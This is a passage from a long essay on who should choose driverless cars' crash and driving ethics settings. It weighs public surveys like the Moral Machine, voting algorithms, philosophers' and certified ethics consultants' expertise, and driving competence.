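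But Takaguchi and colleagues did not ask how likely people were to buy a car whose setting they could choose. They inferred it, partly from the 74 and 82 per cent who were likely to buy a car before hearing about crash programs. Thinking about crashes may have caused some of the later drop. About 77 per cent of the British and 79 per cent of the Japanese participants were likely to buy at least one of the three cars, which is better evidence for offering a choice. However, they were imagining a road on which every car had the same program. With personal settings, someone who wanted a car that saved pedestrians would have to share the road with cars that other people had set selfishly.

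The argument also assumes that people will buy driverless cars. Waymo passengers only order rides, and the service has grown quickly while the company has kept control of how its cars drive. That growth suggests that many people will ride without a say in the settings, though it doesn't show that they would accept a well-publicised rule for sacrificing them.

As a compromise, Takaguchi and colleagues suggest starting with personal settings and making one setting mandatory once driverless cars have largely replaced ordinary ones. Countries might still need different rules. When participants chose between cars at different prices, the British needed a discount equivalent to about £10,700 to accept a car that saved pedestrians instead of one that saved the most people, while the Japanese would have paid about £4,180 extra for the car that saved pedestrians.

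### A car with no ethics setting

Bracanović rejects both personal and mandatory settings. He concedes that a mandatory setting would prevent the most deaths, followed by no setting and then personal settings. He would still choose no setting, because he thinks the few extra lives saved by a mandate don't justify the moral damage.

Part of that damage is to people's autonomy. The state would make life-and-death decisions for them, and would use whoever it sacrificed merely as a means to save others, which Kant forbade. Bracanović thinks that utilitarians, who want the best total outcome, should object too. He compares the mandatory setting to killing a healthy hospital visitor for organs that would save five patients. This would save more lives than it took, but people would be afraid to visit hospitals if they knew it happened there. They would still be afraid if a computer picked the victims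 by lottery, as the philosopher John Harris once imagined. Bracanović expects the mandatory setting to cause more widespread fear, because people use roads far more often than they visit hospitals.

The comparison is strongest for a bystander on the pavement, who is safe until the car swerves at him, and weaker for people in the car's path or inside it, who are already in danger. Bracanović says his argument is conceptual and does not claim to have measured how afraid people would be.

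If no car could have a crash setting, passengers would have no more choice than under Gogoll and Müller's rule. Someone would still have to decide what the cars did instead, and if they always braked in their lane, they would hit whoever was in it. Legally, the ban would be another mandatory setting with different content. *Ethical Issues Regarding "Autonomous Vehicles"* (2021), by France's national committee for digital ethics (CNPEN), lists treating such crashes like any other situation as one option, alongside random choice and explicit rules set by legislation, but recommends none of them.

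The committee was firmer about everyday driving. It would let users choose their destination and route, but would limit them to standardised and certified driving modes, because a car's driving style affects other people's safety. Formosa also argues for a mixture of mandatory default settings and limited user control.

### Asking the public

If the state requires one setting, someone has to write it, and Gogoll and Müller's maxim leaves much of it unspecified. The maxim doesn't say whether a broken leg should be given any weight against a death, and impartial rules can differ on whom to save.

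The largest attempt to ask the public is the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in 2016. Edmond Awad and colleagues showed each visitor 13 randomly selected dilemmas and asked which of two people or groups a driverless car should kill in each. According to *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024), the site gathered almost 40 million decisions from 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Visitors did not have to hold a driving licence, give reasons for their answers or show that they had understood the questions.

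Awad and colleagues measured each preference as a difference in the probability of being spared, averaged over everything else in the scenes.

| Preference | Difference in probability |
|---|---|
| People over pets | 0.58 |
| More lives over fewer | 0.51 |
| Young over old | 0.49 |
| Law-abiding pedestrians over jaywalkers | 0.35 |
| High social status over low | 0.35 |
| Fit over unfit | 0.16 |
| Women over men | 0.12 |
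| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 |

A young person's chance of being spared was 49 percentage points higher than an old person's. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries than elsewhere. Awad and colleagues said that policymakers should at least be aware of these results, not that governments must obey them. But they thought ethicists' recommendations would be "useless" if they departed too far from what the public wanted.

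### Turning answers into votes

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2018), Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues used the answers of 1.3 million Moral Machine visitors to build a program that could decide new dilemmas by a kind of automatic election.

The program first learns a model of each voter. It describes an outcome by its features, such as how many people of each type would survive and whether they crossed the road legally, and gives the voter a weight for each feature. The score of an outcome is then

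score = (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + …

The program looks for the weights that best predict each voter's answers. It allows for inconsistency by assuming that the voter is more likely to choose the higher-scoring outcome, and that this likelihood rises with the gap between the scores. It then averages each weight across all voters. In a new dilemma, it scores the outcomes with the average weights and picks the one with the highest score. The designers can do the averaging beforehand, so a car would have very little to calculate.

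Averaging voters' weights can give a different result from counting their votes. Suppose a car can save either two jaywalkers or one pedestrian who is crossing legally. Two voters give each life a weight of 1 and legal crossing a weight of 0.8, so they prefer to save the jaywalkers, by 2 to 1.8. A third voter gives each life 0.5 and legal crossing 2, and prefers to save the pedestrian, by 2.5 to 1. The average weights are about 0.83 for each life and 1.2 for legal crossing, so the jaywalkers score 1.67 and the pedestrian 2.03. The car saves the pedestrian, although two of the three voters would save the jaywalkers.

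Such reversals may be rare among a million voters, and it could be fair to count strong preferences more. But a large weight in this model may only mean that a voter answered very consistently. The program also had just 13 answers from which to learn all the weights of a voter who played one round.

The voters were also unrepresentative, because they selected themselves. A pensioner without a computer had no vote on whether cars should spare the young, though she has to cross the road too. Collecting more answers from the same sort of people would measure their preferences more precisely but would still leave her out.

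### What the questions left out

Visitors to the Moral Machine knew exactly who would die. Tolmeijer, Arpatzoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, quote Awad and colleagues' admission that this certainty was technologically unrealistic, though necessary to keep the project manageable. A real car might be 70 per cent sure that a shape is a pedestrian and have only a rough estimate of the injury. An engineer who knows that someone prefers two certain survivors to one still doesn't know how much risk that person would accept for a stranger. In their own survey, Tolmeijer and colleagues used more realistic pictures, gave some participants a time limit and included a "no preference" option, and found that such changes led to different answers.

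The options people are given also affect their answers. Paulo and colleagues discuss experiments by Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray, who first offered only two choices and reproduced some of the Moral Machine's results, with 96.1 per cent of participants saving children over elderly people. When participants could also choose to treat both groups equally, only 22.2 per cent still chose the children. The equal-treatment option did not mention killing, so some people may have thought that it saved everyone. Bigman and Gray corrected the wording in a second study of 843 Americans, in which 38.8 per cent chose the children and 61.1 per cent chose equal treatment. Saving more lives remained popular, at 81.6 per cent.

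Awad and colleagues replied that 585,531 visitors could use sliders to adjust a summary of their preferences, and that their strong preferences, including the one for the young, stayed strong. Paulo and colleagues suspect that people may have been reluctant to contradict the answers they had just given. They also note that "equally" could mean ignoring personal features or tossing a coin, and nobody knows which the participants meant.

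The Moral Machine also invited people to discriminate by sex, age, fitness and social status. Rafiee, Breakey and colleagues argue in *People's Perception and Expectation of Moral Settings in Autonomous Vehicles* that none of these should change the value of a person's life. They borrow an example from the philosopher James Rachels. An employer may turn away a blind applicant for a job in air traffic control, because the work requires sight, but has no such reason to exclude people over 40. If a voting system learned that voters preferred executives to homeless people, it would build this preference into the cars. Its designers could delete social status from the list of features, but they would be overruling the voters on moral grounds. They would need moral understanding to know which preferences to delete, and the standing to delete them.

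Rafiee and colleagues tried to ask better questions in a survey of Australians. They left out animals and personal features, and explained the legal position in each of six crashes. They also offered a random choice, which they called the "Objective Decision System". *Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* reported the results in 2025 without the detailed statistics, citing limited space. Random choice was the most popular answer in five of the six crashes. In the other, most participants chose to have the car severely injure a motorcyclist in protective gear rather than let someone die. When the researchers set the random option aside, participants preferred to protect a cyclist who had done nothing wrong rather than five people crossing the road illegally.

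In the survey by Takaguchi and colleagues, by contrast, only about 7 per cent of British participants and 3 per cent of Japanese ones chose a car that decided at random. The samples and the crashes differed, but the wording probably mattered too, because a "random choice" sounds careless and an "objective decision system" that first considers which outcomes are morally justified sounds like something an expert would approve of.

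Rafiee's proposal gives the lottery a much smaller role than the participants did. He would use it only when the principles of avoiding deaths, protecting people who are not at fault and avoiding intentional killing cannot settle the matter. When he applies the proposal to the six crashes, the car never draws lots. There may be good reasons for this, but it means the expert who interpreted the survey had at least as much influence on the setting as the people who answered it.

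### Can large numbers make up for a lack of competence?

A defender of public votes could reply that individual voters don't need to be very competent, because their mistakes will cancel out. The classic argument for this is the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. The theorem applies to a question with two possible answers, one of them right. It assumes that voters answer independently and that each has the same chance of being right. As the number of voters grows, a majority vote becomes more reliable if that chance is above one half and less reliable if it is below.

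| Chance that each voter is right | Majority of 101 voters is right | Majority of 1,001 voters is right |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 84% | about 99.9% |
| 45% | 16% | about 0.1% |

A majority vote can therefore be right much more often than the individual voters, but a small change in their competence can greatly change the result. If a short lesson or test raised each voter's chance of being right from 45 to 55 per cent, the chance of a correct majority among 101 voters would rise from 16 to 84 per cent. The theorem supports checking voters' competence as much as it supports skipping the check.

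Voters' mistakes are probably not independent here, because everyone who visited the Moral Machine saw the same kind of cartoon, with the same false certainty and the same missing option. Voters who see the same misleading picture tend to make the same mistake, and those mistakes don't cancel out. Suppose that half the questions are clear, so that each voter has a 65 per cent chance of being right, and the other half mislead people, so that the chance falls to 45 per cent. Voters are still right 55 per cent of the time on average. But a majority of 101 would be right almost every time on the clear questions and only 16 per cent of the time on the others. That makes about 58 per cent overall, compared with 84 per cent if each voter had a 55 per cent chance on every question. A majority of a million voters would be right only 50 per cent of the time, since it would be wrong on practically every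 misleading question.

The other difficulty is that the theorem assumes there is a right answer. Some questions about settings do have one. There is a fact about how many more head-on collisions would happen if cars gave cyclists another half metre, though most voters lack the driving competence to estimate it and could easily do worse than chance. But there may be no correct weight for the car to give equality over the total number of injuries. If there is none, the theorem does not apply, and if there is one, nobody has an agreed way to check whether voters tend to find it. Bracanović notes that a referendum on capital punishment would not settle whether executions are wrong, however large the majority, and he thinks the same of a vote on the mandatory setting.

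### A political question

Himmelreich thinks it is a similar mistake to look for the right answer in moral theory or in surveys. We don't know which moral theory is correct, he argues, and even if we did, we should hesitate to impose its answer, because people should be free to act on their own beliefs and make certain mistakes. Surveys can show where people disagree and by how much, but how to resolve those disagreements is another moral question people disagree about. A further survey would not settle whether a majority may force everyone else to comply.

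He would ask instead how people who disagree for good reasons can live under shared rules. The answer has to leave individuals some room to pursue their own interests and come from a body with legitimate authority. He suggests making corporate decisions about safety more democratic through government regulation, public deliberation and participation by the people those decisions affect. On this view, Gogoll and Müller give the state a good reason to act, but they don't show that it may impose whatever setting minimises harm. A parliament could reasonably let passengers favour themselves a little, or forbid it, as long as it reached the decision properly.

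A parliament also represents people who don't want driverless cars. Pettendy, in *Almost half of Australians are opposed to self-driving cars*, reports a 2025 survey by the insurance company iSelect, in which 44 per cent of 500 Australians opposed fully driverless cars in their area. These people will still encounter the cars as pedestrians. The French committee would consult the public before allowing driverless cars onto local roads.

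Himmelreich leaves it to researchers from several disciplines to work out what his principles mean for particular policies. Members of parliament choosing a passing distance would need someone to estimate collision rates and explain how each rule would affect people on the road. Rafiee and colleagues would leave the final decision to experts, because lay people have only their personal knowledge to go on, but say that neither engineers nor ethicists should decide alone. Tolmeijer and colleagues cite a proposal to screen the public's preferences for bias, check that they are coherent, and then combine them with expert advice. Whoever does the screening decides which preferences count, and the public can fairly ask what qualifies that person to do it.

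## Moral understanding as the qualification: philosophers and certified ethics consultants

Anyone who screens the public's preferences has to tell good moral reasons from bad ones. Moral philosophers do this for a living, and some American hospitals have ethics consultants who passed an exam in their field. If moral understanding qualifies a person to choose a car's settings, these are the obvious people to consider first. A group at North Carolina State University has asked several hundred philosophers and ethicists to judge ordinary driving.

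### The school run

The group uses the Agent-Deed-Consequence model, which divides a moral judgment about a driver into the driver's character and intentions, whether the driver followed the rules, and the outcome. *Moral judgment in realistic traffic scenarios* (Cecchini, Brantley and Dubljević, 2023) explains that the group gave up trolley-style dilemmas because they set rules against results and leave out character, some participants find them funny, and they have little to do with everyday driving.

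In one of the stories the group uses instead, a parent is rushing to get a child to school when a traffic light ahead turns yellow. The story has eight versions, which vary whether the parent is caring or abusive, whether the parent stops or speeds up to beat the red, and whether the child arrives on time or the car has a minor accident and the child misses school. Each participant sees one version and rates what the parent did from 1 (not at all acceptable) to 10 (completely acceptable).

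Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues (2025), in *Morality on the road*, tried the story on people with at least a master's degree in philosophy, whom they found through a mailing list and North American philosophy departments. They had 274 participants after removing incomplete answers and people who gave the same rating to everything. Each participant also read one version of a story about a man driving his mother's cat to the vet. These are the average ratings for the school run:

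| | Stops at the light | Speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| Caring parent | 7.8 | 4.6 |
| Abusive parent | 4.7 | 2.9 |

The philosophers judged an abusive parent who stopped at a yellow light about as favorably as a caring parent who tried to beat it. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since the researchers asked them to consider everything in the story. But their judgment is little help in deciding how a car should approach a yellow light, because the risk to other traffic is the same whether or not the passenger is a good parent.

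Across both stories, character explained about 5 per cent of the variation in ratings, rule-keeping 10 per cent and the outcome 4 per cent. Ratings did not differ significantly between the versions of the cat story, so Pflanzer and colleagues repeated their analysis without it. In the school run alone, the figures were 15, 12 and 4 per cent.

The researchers also compared philosophers of different schools and found no significant difference in the weight each school gave to character, rules and results. A utilitarian might be expected to care most about the accident, a deontologist, who judges by duties and rules, about the light, and a virtue ethicist about the parent's character. Each participant rated 11 statements about what matters morally, and a program used the ratings to sort the participants into 159 virtue ethicists, 78 utilitarians and 37 deontologists.

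The study doesn't establish Dubljević's claim, in the AlphaGalileo press release *A New Test Can Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions*, that philosophers of every school "all reached the same conclusions". With 37 deontologists spread over eight versions of a story, fewer than five on average would have read each one, so the researchers could easily have missed a real difference. The sorting of philosophers into schools was also rough. On a scale from 1 to 7, the "virtue ethicists" rated the statements about duties and rules higher than the "deontologists" did (5.47 against 5.15), and the statements about happiness and suffering higher than the "utilitarians" did (5.93 against 5.53). Many of the "virtue ethicists" may simply have agreed with most of the statements.

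### Reading the story and watching it

A larger study followed in September 2026. For *Goodness behind a wheel*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) recruited ethicists from a list of scholars who had submitted work to a bioethics journal, and kept 457 for the analysis. About half read slightly adapted versions of the two stories, and the others watched them as computer-generated videos.

| Average rating | Ethicists who read | Ethicists who watched |
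|---|---|---|
| Good driver | 5.01 | 5.97 |
| Bad driver | 3.95 | 2.25 |
| Driver keeps the rule | 3.79 | 4.94 |
| Driver breaks the rule | 5.17 | 3.28 |
| No collision | 5.47 | 4.18 |
| Collision | 3.50 | 4.05 |

Psychologists often express such differences in standard deviations and call anything above 0.8 large. Across readers and watchers together, character made a difference of 1.21 standard deviations and the outcome 0.53. Rule-keeping made a difference of only 0.07, which was not statistically significant, but only because the two groups had opposite preferences that cancelled out. Ethicists who watched the clips preferred drivers who kept the rule, while those who read the stories preferred drivers who broke it. The collision lowered readers' ratings by about two points but did not significantly change watchers' ratings.

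The readers also disagreed with the philosophers of 2025, who had read nearly the same text and preferred drivers who followed the rules. Cecchini and colleagues admit they have no compelling explanation, but suggest that readers may have seen running a stop sign as a breach of convention, or imagined circumstances that excused it. A fault in the stories or the data is also hard to rule out, because similar experts gave opposite answers to nearly the same text.

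This time the three schools were about equal in size, with 142 to 149 people in each, and the researchers again found no significant difference between them. This is better evidence of agreement than the 2025 result, although each ethicist still judged only one version of each story.

In a second experiment, 146 students with no formal background in moral philosophy each watched 15 clips in a room with a 360-degree screen, and none of them drove. A driver of good character raised their personal ratings by 3.3 points, keeping the rules by 0.9 and avoiding a collision by 0.7. These factors mattered in the same order to the ethicists who watched clips. But the experiments differed too much to compare students with ethicists properly, and there were no correct answers for marking either group.

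The group designed these studies to identify features of a story that affect people's judgments, and it found some. It did not design them to test whether training in ethics improves those judgments. Participants also judged finished journeys, in which a careful driver might have been unlucky, while someone choosing a car's settings must judge risks in advance. All the drivers in the stories were human. The researchers did not ask how often participants drove or whether they had a licence, and Cecchini and colleagues recommend asking this in future studies.

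The difference between reading and watching is the most worrying result for a company that wants advice from ethicists. Its advisers might not mind a car that hurries through a yellow light if they read about the case, but might object if they saw the same case on film.

### Are there moral experts?

The philosopher Peter Singer argued in 1972 that moral experts exist. He reasoned that someone who knows the moral concepts, is practised in argument and has plenty of time to gather facts and think should reach a sound conclusion more often than someone without these advantages. For example, a philosopher can spend a month considering how much room a driverless car should leave when passing, while a passenger choosing that distance before a trip would take a few seconds.

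Some evidence suggests that philosophers reason unusually well. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman are sceptical about philosophers' expertise, but their paper *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* cites two findings in favour of that expertise. Philosophers did better than others on a set of simple maths problems with tempting wrong answers, and philosophy graduate students were substantially better at evaluating arguments and evidence than several other groups, including schoolteachers. But people who are good at reasoning may choose philosophy, so neither finding shows that training in philosophy improves reasoning.

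The main objection is that nobody can check a moral expert's answers independently. A driving examiner can see a candidate hit the kerb, but an examiner who marks a moral answer wrong has only another moral judgment to go by. Nobody could tell from crash reports whether a car should minimise expected deaths, as Contissa and colleagues prefer, or follow Leben's rule and protect whoever would be worst off.

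A defender can reply that parts of a moral judgment can be checked. An examiner can see whether a candidate has the facts right, treats similar cases alike and considers everyone affected. A candidate who gives cyclists more room without considering the oncoming driver has made a mistake under any moral theory. These checks would let an examiner fail some candidates, but they wouldn't prove that the others were right, since a consistent egoist could pass.

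Even if moral experts exist, it may be wrong to take their word on moral questions. A motorist can accept a mechanic's word that his brakes are worn without knowing anything about brakes. But if he sets his car to favour himself over cyclists because a philosopher told him this was right, he has no answer of his own when a cyclist asks him why, and having one is part of moral understanding. Philosophers who distrust moral deference think people should see the reasons for themselves.

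This objection seems weaker for the rules of the road than for private life. Most drivers obey a speed limit without being able to defend the exact number, and a cyclist is no worse off for that, so long as the limit is justified and someone accountable can explain it to her. Philosophers who helped choose a setting would need to publish their reasons so that a parliament or the public could reject their advice, which would make them advisers instead of authorities. Limiting them to this role might also be wise commercially, since Cecchini and colleagues warned in 2023 that people might refuse to use cars whose principles came only from a small group of experts.

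### The order of the questions

If training and reflection improve moral judgment, they should at least protect people from influences that everyone agrees are irrelevant. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested this in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* with pairs of well-known puzzles. In Switch, their version of the trolley problem, someone can flip a switch to divert a runaway boxcar from five people to one. In Push, the only way to stop the boxcar is to push a heavy man in front of it. Most people think pushing the man is worse, but people who read Push first tend to judge flipping the switch more harshly than people who read Switch first.

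Philosophers changed their answers with the order about as much as other academics and people outside universities did. The order also seemed to affect the principles they accepted. After the puzzles, the researchers asked about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. It is the standard explanation of why flipping the switch might be acceptable when pushing is not. The results appear in Schwitzgebel (2012), *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*:

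| Philosophers who accepted the doctrine | Order favouring it | Order against it |
|---|---|---|
| Order of Switch and Push varied | 62% | 46% |
| Order of two pairs of puzzles varied | 70% | 28% |
| Same two pairs, ethics specialists with a PhD | 62% | 29% |

They had all read the same puzzles before they answered. In Schwitzgebel's interpretation, a philosopher's skill in such cases lies partly in finding principles to defend judgments she has already made for other reasons.

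Jeremy Pierce, commenting on the post, objected that looking for a principle to fit one's judgments about cases is a respectable way to do ethics. Schwitzgebel accepted that people might find a true principle this way, but answered that the judgments depended on something the philosophers themselves would reject as a reason. Another commenter, Michael Straight, thought trolley problems were too contrived for anybody to answer consistently, and Schwitzgebel partly agreed.

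In their later study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave philosophers a better chance to avoid the effect. They compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy with 921 academics from other fields. They told half of each group to consider arguments on both sides and different versions of each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others.

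Across both groups, 24 per cent of participants rated Push and Switch as equally bad or good when Switch came first, and 45 per cent when Push came first. The researchers found no significant reduction in this order effect among philosophers, even those who claimed expertise on these puzzles or said they already had a stable opinion. Among professors specialising in ethics, the share who gave equal ratings rose from 26 to 56 per cent when Switch came second, compared with a rise from 42 to 52 per cent among the other philosophers. There were few specialists, so their larger shift may be due to chance.

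Wording mattered even more. Participants imagined a disaster that would kill hundreds of people, and chose between saving some of them for certain and gambling on saving everyone. Among philosophers, 79 per cent gambled when the options were worded in terms of how many would "die", but only 32 per cent did when equivalent options were worded in terms of how many would "be saved". Among other academics, the figures were 83 and 43 per cent.

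The later study did not replicate the earlier finding that order affects whether philosophers accept double effect. In the later study, 59 per cent accepted it when Switch came first and 62 per cent when Switch came second, a difference that could easily be chance. The evidence that order affects philosophers' judgments about cases is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it affects their principles.

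The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that the wording effect may be rational, because people could read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect when it came second, but the effect was smaller. Experts would also have known that the researchers meant exact numbers.

Horvath and Wiegmann's results in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* are slightly more favorable to philosophers. They tested five such effects on moral philosophers and lay people. In one story, a man can make a noise to lure a shark away from five swimmers, but it will then kill a fisherman. Lay people were more willing to approve when the question mentioned the five he would save than when it mentioned the fisherman he would kill, while philosophers were not significantly affected. The disaster wording influenced both groups.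 Across all five stories, the effect on philosophers was somewhat smaller, but not significantly so, and one of the researchers conceded that the shark result would not be significant after correcting for testing several effects at once. Tobia et al. had reported that philosophers judged an act differently depending on whether they imagined doing it themselves. Horvath and Wiegmann found no sign of this bias, so some of the evidence against philosophers may be as weak as the evidence in their favor.

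The same thing could happen with a car's settings. On the invented figures for passing a cyclist, a fleet that leaves 1.5 metres instead of 1.0 would have 52 fewer collisions with cyclists a year and 13 more with oncoming cars. Advisers may approve the wider gap if they hear only about the 52 but hesitate if they hear only about the 13. Warning them might not be enough. When a reader, Aaron Maltais, suggested telling philosophers about order effects, Schwitzgebel replied that doing so could reduce the effects or, by making philosophers more anxious to seem consistent, increase them.

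It would be safer for whoever runs the panel to give every adviser both descriptions, vary the order between advisers, use film as well as text, and ask about the same trade-off again a week later. Advisers whose recommendations changed with the wording could then reconsider them before they were programmed into a car. A stable recommendation could still be wrong, but this procedure would catch one kind of error in philosophers and everyone else.

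### Can an examiner measure moral reasoning?

Pflanzer and colleagues' questionnaire would not help select qualified people, because it measures which moral theory a person favours and does not rank utilitarians above or below deontologists. Of the psychological tests that do rank people, the two best known are the Defining Issues Test and the Moral Competence Test. Both start from Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that moral reasoning develops in stages. At the lowest stages people think about punishment and their own advantage, later about approval, law and social order, and finally about principles that anyone could accept.

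James Rest developed the Defining Issues Test in the 1970s. It presents dilemmas, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife, each with a list of 12 considerations. The person taking the test ranks the four most important, which earn 4, 3, 2 and 1 points in order. The main score is the percentage of points that go to considerations from Kohlberg's highest stages. Someone who ranks such considerations first and third on one dilemma gets 6 points out of 10, or 60 per cent. Her opinion on whether the man should steal the drug does not affect the score.

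People taking Georg Lind's Moral Competence Test give their opinion on a dilemma, then rate arguments on both sides from −4 to +4. The score measures how much their ratings depend on the quality of the arguments. In a simplified example with invented ratings, Ann and Ben both think a car should leave cyclists 1.5 metres of space.

| Argument | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Good argument for 1.5 metres | +4 | +4 |
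| Poor argument for 1.5 metres | +4 | −1 |
| Good argument against | −4 | +2 |
| Poor argument against | −4 | −3 |

Ann likes every argument for her side and dislikes every argument against it. Quality explains none of the variation in her ratings, so she scores 0. Ben's average rating is 0.5, and the squared distances of his four ratings from that average add up to 29. He gives good arguments 3 on average and poor ones −2. Both figures are 2.5 from his overall average, so quality accounts for 4 × 2.5² = 25 of the 29. His score is 25/29, or 86 out of 100. The real test has two dilemmas and uses Kohlberg's six stages to grade the arguments.

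The Defining Issues Test therefore measures which considerations a person thinks important, and the Moral Competence Test measures whether she can recognise a good argument for the side she opposes. Someone who chooses settings for a whole fleet will hear from cyclists, passengers and motorists who want different things. Ben seems better suited to that job than Ann, though the test doesn't show whether his choice of 1.5 metres is right.

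Both tests have a moral theory built into the marking, because someone had to decide which arguments count as better. In 1983 Nicholas Emler and colleagues had students retake the Defining Issues Test, answering as a political radical would. Right-wing and moderate students scored higher than they had when answering as themselves. This suggests that the score partly reflects politics, and that candidates for a licence could learn to fake a high score.

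The scores do not predict conduct very well either. Augusto Blasi reviewed the research on moral reasoning and behaviour in 1980 and found that most studies reported some connection, but its strength varied widely. For the Defining Issues Test, researchers commonly report correlations of about 0.3, so scores account for only about 9 per cent of the variation in behaviour. The evidence on the Moral Competence Test is thinner, and much of it comes from Lind and his collaborators. Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared ethics professors with other professors on matters such as voting and courtesy at conferences, and found that the ethicists behaved no better overall.

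This matters less for a car's settings than it would for a driver. A driver may know that he should wait behind a cyclist but pass her anyway because he is late. A car follows its setting even when the person who chose it would have lost patience. That person may still be tempted to choose a setting that suits them or their employer, but rules on conflicts of interest would probably deal with this better than a reasoning test.

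### A certificate in hospital ethics

American hospitals have had to decide what qualifies someone to advise on moral questions. In its 1976 ruling on the Karen Ann Quinlan case, the New Jersey Supreme Court directed hospitals to set up ethics committees, according to *It's Worth What You Can Sell It for*. The body that accredits hospitals now expects them to have a process for ethical conflicts but does not require consultants. Ethics consultants have included doctors, nurses, social workers, chaplains, lawyers and philosophers.

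A healthcare ethics consultant helps when, for example, a family and a doctor disagree about continuing treatment. In 1998, after six three-day meetings over two years, 21 scholars produced the first American list of the skills and knowledge that consultants need (*Conceptualizing and Fostering the Quality of CES Through a Dutch National Network* describes this history). A certificate, Healthcare Ethics Consultant-Certified (HEC-C), came two decades later. It is awarded by a commission within the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities (ASBH). Six of the commission's seven members come from the field and one represents the public.

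ASBH's *Healthcare Ethics Consultant-Certified (HEC-C) Examination Candidate Handbook* (2020) requires a bachelor's degree in any subject and 400 hours of clinical ethics experience in the previous four years, or about two hours a week. The commission audits a random sample of applications by requesting an official transcript and contacting a supervisor or colleague to confirm the hours. The 2021 exam cost $450 for ASBH members and $650 for others. Candidates could take it at a test centre or at home, with an invigilator watching through a webcam. The certificate expires unless the holder renews it, and the commission can revoke it.

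The HEC-C exam has 110 multiple-choice questions. According to a post from Baylor College of Medicine, the requirements seem fairly lenient compared with those of other medical professions, and ethicists disagree about the programme. *What the HEC-C?*, an analysis by a team that had prepared for the exam, reported both benefits and weaknesses after the first year. Relias Media's *Task Force Aims to Grow HEC-C Program* notes that the field has no clear consensus on how to assess competence. A defender of the programme told Relias Media that evidence supports the exam and the entry rules, and that ethicists would never have started if they had waited to get everything right.

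Ethicists had already tried another method, in which trained raters evaluated portfolios of cases that consultants submitted, as Horner, an ethicist at Baylor, recalls in *More Than 300 Clinical Ethicists Have Earned HEC-C Credential*. A portfolio shows what a consultant did when a family was angry and the facts were unclear, which a multiple-choice question cannot do. But portfolios take much longer to mark, and raters may disagree. Horner's team expects hospitals to assume that the certificate means roughly what a nurse's licence means. If hospitals do assume this, they may be trusting the certificate too much.

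ASBH describes its exam as "legally defensible, reliable, and valid". *Validity of a new assessment rubric for a short-answer test* explains that an exam is valid if the conclusions people draw from its results are justified for a particular purpose. A good score on the HEC-C should mean that the candidate knows the field, that she can use this knowledge with a real family, and that patients are better off as a result. The way the commission built the exam supports the first of these inferences. It worked with testing experts and experienced consultants, and its chair, Cohn, says in *Certification Now Possible for Clinical Ethics Consultants* that the society followed a national body's criteria for certification programmes. To support the other two, researchers would have to compare certified consultants with uncertified ones.

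A randomised study of 62 patients in East Asia, *To evaluate the effectiveness of health care ethics consultation*, comes closer to measuring results. It assigned patients whose doctors or nurses had asked for an ethics consultation either to receive one or to have the usual care. The consultation group spent less time in intensive care and in hospital, and the same proportion survived. The study ended in 2012, before the HEC-C existed, so it cannot show that certified consultants do better. A shorter stay is also an odd measure of good ethics unless we know that the patients and families were content with the decisions.

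### What a certificate for car settings could borrow

Some of the HEC-C's requirements would transfer easily. A regulator could require recent experience, check it by random audit, make the certificate expire, and put members of the public on the commission that sets the standard. The 400 hours would have to involve different work, perhaps reviewing near misses, comparing settings in simulation, and explaining the results to cyclists' groups and passengers.

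A multiple-choice exam would suit questions with correct answers, such as how great a risk a car will impose on its passenger when the ethical knob is at 0.8. A candidate who gets that wrong should not choose a limit for other people's knobs. But the exam could not show whether she had good reasons for preferring 0.5 to 0.8. A portfolio seems better for that. She could submit settings she has recommended, with the reasons she would give to each person they put at risk, and trained raters could check whether she had overlooked anyone. Raters who disagreed with her choice would still have to pass her if she had defended it well.

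Few passengers would spend 400 hours and several hundred dollars on an ethics certificate to choose their own car's moral settings. The certificate only makes sense for the small number of people who choose or approve settings for a whole fleet, at a manufacturer, a regulator or an expert committee.

Certification would not give ethics consultants the authority to set a driverless car's moral preferences. A consultant has a role in a hospital because the hospital assigned it to her, and the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities (ASBH) includes this in its definition of the job. She also advises people who are in the room, know their own case and can ignore her. A cyclist never asked for a consultation and cannot refuse the car's setting. A certified consultant would therefore need to be appointed by a public body that could overrule or dismiss her.

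The certificate would also have to cover driving. ASBH requires clinical hours, presumably because someone who has only read about hospitals will misjudge what happens in them, and the same is true of roads. Cecchini and colleagues favour combining lay people's intuitions with the judgment of ethicists and policymakers and the practical knowledge of engineers and drivers.

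## Driving competence as the qualification: licensed, professional and racing drivers

Most adults in rich countries already hold a driving licence. If the people who choose a driverless car's moral settings need to understand traffic, a government could require that licence, or a harder one such as a bus or racing licence. The test centres and examiners already exist, and the examiners would not have to agree on a moral theory to grade the tests.

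### What an experienced driver can foresee

Engineers often set a car's following distance in seconds. At 50 km/h a car covers about 14 metres a second, so a two-second gap is about 28 metres. An experienced driver knows what that gap looks like through a windscreen. She has had to brake because the car ahead stopped suddenly, so one second probably strikes her as too short. She also knows that on a busy motorway other cars will move into a long gap and leave her with a short one. A person who has never driven might pick one second because it sounds like plenty of time, or five because more sounds safer.

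Suppose a hedge hides a side road until a car is 12 metres away. According to the Highway Code, Britain's official guide to road rules, a typical car needs 12 metres to stop from 20 mph and 23 metres from 30 mph. Braking alone takes 14 of those 23 metres, so even a computer with instant reactions could not stop in time from 30 mph. A good driver slows down before she can see whether anything is coming. If a carmaker offered her a setting that did the same, she would understand why it was worth a few seconds' delay.

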